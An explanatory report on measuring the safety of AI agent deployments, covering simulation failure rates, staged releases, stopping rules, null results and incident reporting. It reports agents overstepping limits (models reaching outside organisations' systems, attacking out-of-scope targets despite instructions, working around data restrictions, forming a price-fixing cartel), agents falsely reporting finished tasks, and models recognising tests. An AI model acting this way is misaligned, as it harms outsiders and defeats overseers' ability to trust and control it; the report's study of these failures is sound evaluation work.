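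The saving depends on knowing how often dangerous cases occur. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, the company would see about 12 in a year of records. Even if it recognised every one, a count of 12 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about half to 1.75 times the estimate. The result combines the frequency from the records with the failure rate from the simulation, so an error in either affects it.

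The simulated failure rate may also be too low if the agent or monitor recognises the test, or if real fraudsters are more inventive than the tester. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, suggests multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when it is less certain that the simulation matches deployment. The size of the factor is a judgement. If a simulation finds no failures, multiplying the observed rate still gives zero, so the company should multiply the upper bound instead. With 300 clean cases and a factor of ten, the bound becomes ten failures per million payments, and the company would need 3,000 clean cases to bring it back to one per million.

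The earlier report also recommends exploring rare failures by stressing a simulated system rather than running it many times under normal conditions. A tester can break the connection between two agents, corrupt a message or add a malfunctioning agent. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests and measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

Weighting the simulation's results cannot account for a danger that the simulation leaves out, such as an attack through the company's expense system. Live operation could reveal such a danger, but after a year of 120,000 payments without a disaster, dangers missing from the simulation could still cause one as often as once in 40,000 payments.

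### Releasing in stages

A company that can't prove in advance that a disaster is rare enough can still limit the damage one would cause. The 2025 Gradient Institute report recommends four stages: simple simulations, a sandbox with realistic constraints, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the operator should investigate before going further.

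The payments company could divide the live part of this sequence into three steps of three months each:

| Agents using the monitor | Largest payment without a human check | Payments in three months | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The bounds remain far above one in a million. The company's protection comes from the cap on payments, which limits the loss from a single mistake during the first step to $1,000. But the cap also prevents the first step from providing direct evidence about a $20,000 payment, so the company must treat each increase as a new test.

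Extra supervision can hide problems in a similar way. The 2025 report warns that people may work more closely with the agents during a pilot than they will later, hiding coordination failures that emerge once they step back. If a finance manager informally checks every payment during the first step, a clean record partly reflects those checks. The company could reduce the checking to its planned level before each step ends.

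A staged release also needs a stopping rule, set before the results arrive. Human review currently lets through about 70 improper payments in 10,000. At that rate, about seven a month would get through from the first 20 agents. The company might return these agents to human review if an audit finds 13 or more in a month. If the monitor is as good as the reviewers, the rule would still be triggered by chance in 2.7 percent of months. If the monitor lets through twice as many, the rule would have a 64 percent chance of being triggered in the first month and an 87 percent chance within two months.

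Each monthly check adds another opportunity for a false alarm. Over six months, a monitor as good as the reviewers would have about a 15 percent chance of triggering the rule at least once. A higher threshold would reduce that risk but take longer to catch a bad monitor. The company should stop the release after one confirmed case of the failure that the directors fear most, rather than wait for more cases to accumulate.

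Someone must also be able to enforce the stopping rule. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. If the agent has started other agents, the shutdown must stop those too, or they may keep working unsupervised. The company should test the shutdown before the first live payment, because the stopping rule depends on it.

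The case for such gradual evidence is strongest when nobody can list everything an agent might do. Reid and colleagues note that many organisations keep agents in the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. They suggest an organisation could evaluate an agent more like an apprentice, building up evidence of its suitability over time. But they point out that an organisation can't hold an AI system accountable for what it does. The people who widen its permissions therefore have to accept that responsibility.

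### When a contained test reaches real people

The calculations above assume that simulated failures are harmless, but in July 2026 two organisations found that their tests of AI models' hacking abilities had reached outsiders. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards in such tests to measure what it can do without them, so a mistake in the test environment can expose outsiders to a more dangerous system than the public version.

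Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems in six of 141,006 runs. Four of those six runs affected the same organisation, so they are much weaker evidence about how often such failures occur than four unrelated incidents would be.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own models' intrusion into Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. The test had therefore been partly live for about three months while its operators believed it was contained. It had no stopping rule for harm to outsiders because nobody thought outsiders were involved.

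The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately ran its tests with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions.

AISI says the actions formed a few connected patterns, mostly from one agent's sustained activity, and that some agents used what an earlier agent had left behind. The runs affected one another, so 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often a model would behave this way. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, because AISI gave all its agents internet access.

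AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI detected it through general security monitoring because it had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitors that can block actions outside a test's scope. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test runs and checking outside evaluators' environments more rigorously.

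AISI later studied similar behaviour in a simulation with no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

AISI used information from earlier incidents to create conditions in which a rare, dangerous failure became common enough to compare models. The 29.2 percent is the failure rate under those conditions, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, evaluators would also need to know how often users create such conditions and how often the filters fail.

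GPT-5.5's result of zero needs similar caution. If the three models had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits the published percentages is 48 each. Zero failures in 48 runs would leave an upper bound of about 6 percent on the true failure rate, close to the rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The data would then show a clear difference between GPT-6 Astra and the two older models, but not between those two.

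AISI named the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, but judged that the behaviour could occur outside a simulation. It also noted that scenarios based on past incidents don't reveal new kinds of failure.

Setup errors can occur even in a full simulation. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, 2026) describes a more recent AISI test in which a misconfiguration gave models more access inside the simulated network than the researchers intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, but the error weakened the result because the models started from an easier position than planned. Internet access was off throughout, so the models did not have the route to outside systems that the July tests had left open.

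### Legal routes to live testing

Organisations that test on real people also need rules about whom they may expose and for how long. The European Union has written such rules into law, while Britain's financial regulator offers firms a voluntary programme.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, lets developers test certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, in real conditions before putting them on the market. The developer must submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain its approval, although silence for 30 days generally counts as approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

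Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, with a limited exception for law enforcement. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

These conditions limit harm better than they produce evidence about rare failures. A system that handled 10,000 cases a month would complete 60,000 in six months. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 20,000 cases, or one in 40,000 with the extension. A regulator who wanted stronger evidence would need data from simulation or from other deployments.

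Consent and reversibility are also better safeguards for a credit decision than for an agent with internet access. A loan applicant can agree to take part, and a bank employee can overturn a mistaken refusal. The organisations that Anthropic's models reached were not participants, so nobody could have asked for their consent in advance. Reid and colleagues add that once an agent commits to something or transfers data across an organisational boundary, its operator can't reverse the action alone. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted contacts would protect outsiders more reliably than a consent form for participants.

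The UK's Financial Conduct Authority takes a more advisory approach. Its AI Live Testing programme, which began in 2025, helps selected firms evaluate and monitor AI systems they are ready to use in the market. Financial firms don't generally need the regulator's permission to adopt AI, so the programme offers support during a launch rather than a legal exemption. The regulator's Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and synthetic data to firms at an earlier stage.

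A bank could use the sandbox to generate thousands of examples of the kinds of fraud that appear only once or twice in its records, then use live testing to learn how often the conditions for those frauds arise among its customers. The synthetic data can't show this, because whoever generated it decided how common each kind of fraud would be.

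## What failed deployments teach

Suppose the payments company turns the $500 rule on for a random half of its payments. After a month, it finds 50 improper payments among the 5,000 that the rule covered and 50 among the 5,000 that it didn't. This is a null result, meaning that the study detected no effect. At least four situations could have produced these numbers.

| Explanation | How it might arise | How the company could check |
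|---|---|---|
| Nobody properly applied the rule | Some payments still go through an older program that never calls it | Submit a fake $600 payment and see whether the software holds it |
| The rule was on but did not work | Reviewers approve almost everything | Plant improper payments in the review queue and count how many they refuse |
| The rule worked but the measure missed it | The company counts only the improper payments it discovers | Audit a random sample of payments from both halves |
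| The study was too small | A useful effect disappeared in the month's random variation | Calculate the range of effects that fits the data |

A flawed measure can hide a success. If the company makes 100 improper payments and discovers 40 percent, it counts 40. If the review cuts the true number to 80 but also makes staff more alert, so that they discover half, the company still counts 40.

The fake payment is the cheapest check and should come first, because the other three mean little if the rule was never on.

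### How many payments a null result needs

Suppose the reviewers catch a third of the 60 improper payments above $500, so the rule lowers the overall rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. The number of payments needed in each group to detect this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these rates,

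n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000

At 10,000 payments a month, the company would need seven months to fill both groups. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

| True fall in the improper rate | Payments per group | Time to fill both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 1 month |
| 1.0% to 0.7% | 15,000 | 3 months |
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 | 7 months |
| 1.0% to 0.9% | 148,000 | 30 months |

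A one-month study would have only about an 18 percent chance of detecting the fall from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval around the company's null result runs from a fall of 0.39 percentage points to a rise of 0.39, so the rule could be preventing more than a third of improper payments or causing a similar number of additional ones.

A null result from a larger study can show that the rule isn't worth its cost. At the earlier costs of $1,000 per improper payment and $15,000 a month for reviews, the rule has to stop 15 payments a month, a fall of 0.15 points, to pay for itself. Equal counts after seven months would give an interval of about 0.147 points either side of zero. That just excludes a fall of 0.15 points, so the company could conclude that the rule doesn't pay for itself, though not that it has no effect.

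The company can save time by counting only payments that the rule can affect. Among payments above $500, the improper rate would fall from 6 to 4 percent. Detecting that drop requires about 1,900 payments per group, or less than four months in total. But this works only if staff don't split orders into payments below $500, because those would drop out of the count.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

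*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures that an AI personal assistant's own checks missed. Wu later tried a monitor in log mode on the same assistant. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a daily digest, and sends the results to its user. By the end of the study it had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which a daily audit runs to confirm that the assistant still follows its written rules.

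Wu recorded 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed in live use while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A text tool that works differently on macOS stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| The code assumed something false about the live system | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
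| The system lost or diluted an error message | 5 | An exhausted free quota reached the user only as "HTTP 502" |
| A model turned bad input into believable text | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

Some examples overlap categories. The stopped monitoring script, for instance, also left the system blind, since nothing was watching the monitor.

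A person reading the output found about 70 percent of the failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu gives this figure as a rough share rather than a count, and it may be too high for silent failures in general. Wu could include only failures that somebody had found, and some may still have been hidden when the study ended. A broken backup, for example, is likely to stay hidden longer than a strange digest because it doesn't change what the user reads. Wu also warns that the system has an unusually attentive operator.

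### What zero prevention means

Wu then audited the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place beforehand could have caught each one, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure. The earlier checks would have fully prevented none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. The later checks would block 13. He concludes that audits are good at stopping old failures from returning but not at predicting new ones.

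The zero is weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion, because prevented incidents never enter the sample. Suppose 150 faults arise in a system and its checks stop 135 of them, or 90 percent, before they do harm. An audit of the remaining 15 incidents would find that the checks had prevented none. The audit would give the same result if only 15 faults arose and the checks stopped none of them.

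Wu acknowledges this problem with his software tests, since anything they caught never became a silent incident. The same applies to the governance checks, so to measure prevention he would need to count the faults they stopped as well as those they missed.

In 12 of the 15 cases in the audit, the checks missed the fault because it lay in an area that nobody had thought to check, so using the existing checks more carefully would have done little good. Wu recommends reading the output, testing in the real operating environment and asking what could break without anyone noticing.

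The 87 percent is Wu's judgement of how the new checks would perform if the 15 faults returned, not a measured result, and it includes checks that he judged at least half effective. Claude helped him build the system and write the incident reports, and it drafted the paper, so no independent assessor scored the results. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, so somebody else could repeat the audit.

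Checks written after a fault can, as expected, block that fault, but how Wu used each lesson seems to matter more. He fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. When he turned lessons into automatic scans of the whole codebase, none of the faults they covered had recurred by the end of the study, though some scans were only a few weeks old. New forms of silent failure still kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

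### Checks that ran empty

For months, 67 of the 827 checks tested nothing. The audit program read each check's code from under one heading in a settings file, but the code for these 67 was under another. For each one, the program ran an empty instruction without an error and recorded a pass.

Wu discovered the fault through a practice he calls sabotage validation. Whenever he adds a check, he breaks the system in a way the check should detect, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then repairs the system. One new check raised no alarm during its sabotage test, and when he investigated, he found the other empty checks. The practice also exposed checks that searched for a forbidden phrase and found it only in their own code.

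An empty result can also mislead when the tool that returned it was denied access. In the 60-day failure, macOS blocked the backup program from accessing an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. Wu now records "access denied" separately, so that he can tell whether a check found no problems or was blocked.

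The payments company could test its own rule by sending a $600 payment to an account it owns. If the payment goes through, the first explanation in the table is correct. The company should repeat the test after every software update and try each route that a real payment can take. A successful test shows only that the rule catches this kind of payment, not that it catches split orders.

### A shop with an AI manager

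In Project Vend, the governance mechanism was a second agent that supervised the first. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, began by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while people restocked the fridge.

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days. It once claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

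Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models, improved Claudius's instructions and given it better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. It had also added a merchandise designer and a chief executive, both AI agents. Claudius had to report to the chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided on requests for financial leniency towards customers.

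Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived, but other concessions increased. The table adds invented costs to Anthropic's figures to show why this matters.

| Concession | Change Anthropic reported | Invented cost before | Invented cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $500 | $100 |
| Free items | Halved | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $200 | $600 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $200 | $400 |
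| Total | | $1,100 | $1,200 |

With these costs, the shop would give away more money than before, but a manager who tracked only discounts would call the supervisor a success. The actual amount given away could have risen or fallen. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the supervisor, Cash.

The supervisor was certainly active, since it refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency, though it approved about eight times as many. Disobedience by Claudius was probably not the problem either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment in which a chief executive agent supervised two other agents for months, and neither tried to overrule or bypass it. The second explanation, that the mechanism was on but the supervisor made poor decisions, fits better. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and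 shared many of its weaknesses. Both were too eager to please, and they sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic considers mandatory procedures one of the most effective changes. Claudius had to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Like the verdict on Cash, this is the operators' judgement. Nobody can attribute the improvement to any one change, because the operators kept changing the system throughout and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

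In a trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, Claudius followed its rules strictly while only a handful of employees could talk to it, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, which carries a Hebrew version of the newsroom's account. The newsroom then let in almost 70 journalists. This first version of Claudius had no supervisor, and within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The small pilot had not exposed it to enough people who wanted to mislead it. Anthropic later added a supervisor, Cash. The trial lost more than $1,000 in three weeks, but that total covers both versions, so it doesn't show whether Cash helped. Claudius had also gained permission to buy items costing up to $80 without human approval, which may have added to the loss.

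Human approval worked in at least one other case. The Andon Labs report covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Customers persuaded one agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to complete every purchase, and no order went out. The company also used language models to look for misconduct, but gave them only short stretches of conversation to save money. They often couldn't verify an agent's claims.

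*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how the experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Andon Labs gave one agent $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders in the shop's first two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its Stockholm café, where the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

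The agent managing the café later made the same kind of mistake as a reader who takes Wu's zero at face value. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) says the team asked the agent to justify the café's opening hours. It replied that they were the best possible hours because the café had no sales outside them. The café had never opened outside those hours, so its records couldn't show whether anyone would have come.

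### The same business in simulation

Project Vend grew out of a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending business. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The live shop had similar trouble. Its agent, Claudius, forgot its decisions and lost track of what it was.

In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average final bank balance over five runs. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, and contrasts this with the loss in the newsroom. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

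The difference between the simulated profit and the real loss doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the models and customers also differed. The simulation used Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in the newsroom, and only the newsroom had journalists trying to get a free PlayStation.

The two settings also gave agents different opportunities to misbehave. In a version of the simulation with several competing businesses, agents formed a price-fixing cartel, which an agent running a single office shop could not do because it had no competitors. The live agents faced customers who flattered them, lied to them and kept trying for weeks. Andon Labs used what it learned from the real machines to add dishonest suppliers and late deliveries to *Vending-Bench 2*.

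Some misconduct seen in simulation may not occur in live deployment. Petersson describes an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model that considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and could not suffer.

Simulations can produce disappointing results too. When Opus 4.8 scored much worse than the older Opus 4.7, Petersson and his colleagues first suspected that their benchmark was faulty. They then read in Anthropic's documentation that the company had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. This made a real decline more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the removal caused it.

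### From one case to a rate

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to find failures rather than count them. They gave six agents persistent memory, email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

The paper presents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without verifying that it had deleted the information.

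Shapira and colleagues argue that one counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and eleven cases are plenty. The cases refute any claim that such agents never disclose private information. A company could reasonably refuse to give a similar agent access to its customers' bank details based on this evidence alone.

The cases don't show how often such failures happen. The paper also describes five unsuccessful attempts to break the agents, but 11 out of 16 is not a failure rate, because the team chose which cases to present and the 11 could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000. Even a complete count would apply only to researchers who were trying to break the agents. In ordinary use, the rate would also depend on how often people make such attempts.

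The cases also cannot show which mechanism would have helped, because the agents could use tools without restriction and the study had no comparison group with an approval step or a monitor.

Petersson describes a way to estimate how often models would repeat a failure seen in live deployment. An AI-run radio station, using a Gemini model, had played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener requested it. His team copied the station's history up to the request, then had several models continue it in simulation, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none.

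The copied history also seemed to make the agents less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. But the rates apply only to one request at one station. Even with no failures in 25 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11 percent.

### Why failures go unpublished

Some operators never learn that their system failed, and many of those that do have reasons not to report it. A report can embarrass the company, invite legal claims or show attackers its weaknesses. A null result is less risky to publish, but it takes time to write up and may interest nobody.

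Other organisations may also want the details kept private. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. The company left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems.

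Selective publication distorts what everyone else learns. Suppose 100 companies each run the one-month test of the $500 rule, which truly lowers the improper rate by 0.2 percentage points. About 18 would find a statistically significant fall. Because a fall must look large to be significant in one month of data, those 18 would report an average fall of about 0.47 points. If the other 82 published nothing, the rule would look more than twice as effective as it is.

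Incident reports can be biased in the opposite direction, since an agent that orders eggs for a kitchen without a stove makes a better story than one that orders correctly. These reports can show the variety of possible failures, but not how often each occurs, because the counts would mostly reflect which stories people enjoyed telling.

### What an incident report should contain

Wu cites earlier work by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan on what reports about agents should include, and argues for adding how long the failure went undetected and who finally noticed it. His own reports also divide the cause into three parts. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier spreads it, and the concealer hides it.

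In the assistant's invented "platform crisis", the trigger was a malformed character in text from the web, which caused an error message. The amplifier was that the software saved this message where the next step expected source material, so the model wrote an analysis of the error as if it were news. The concealer was the lack of any check comparing the analysis with its sources. Removing the malformed character would have fixed only that day's report. Wu instead stopped error messages from entering the data, which broke the chain. In his records, every failure that recurred had been fixed only at its trigger.

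A useful report from the payments company might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The company paid a fraudster $6,000 |
| Exposure | Reviewers had handled 1,900 payments since the rule began |
| Silent period | 19 days |
| Who noticed | The real supplier, when its money didn't arrive |
| Trigger | A fake email with new bank details |
| Amplifier | Agents copy bank details from emails into a list that all 200 of them use |
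| Concealer | The monitor couldn't open the list and recorded "no problems" |
| State of the rule | On; a reviewer approved the payment because the details matched the list |
| Versions | The models, instructions and threshold in use that day |
| Test of the repair | A second fake email now triggers an alarm |

Reporting the number of payments reviewed lets readers estimate a fraud rate. One fraud in 1,900 payments is compatible with a true rate from about one in 75,000 to one in 340. Ten companies with similar systems could narrow this wide range by combining their figures, provided that those with no frauds also reported how many payments they had reviewed.

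Other companies can tell from the state of the rule which of the four explanations applies. Here the software held the payment, so they should check where their reviewers get the bank details. Testing whether their own software would hold such a payment would teach them little. The company can publish all this without naming the supplier or revealing the wording of the email.

It should also publish the number of frauds that its reviewers stopped, because the $6,000 loss alone doesn't show how well the approval step works. If the reviewers stopped nine frauds and missed one, the step works fairly well but has a gap. If they stopped none, it may not work at all.
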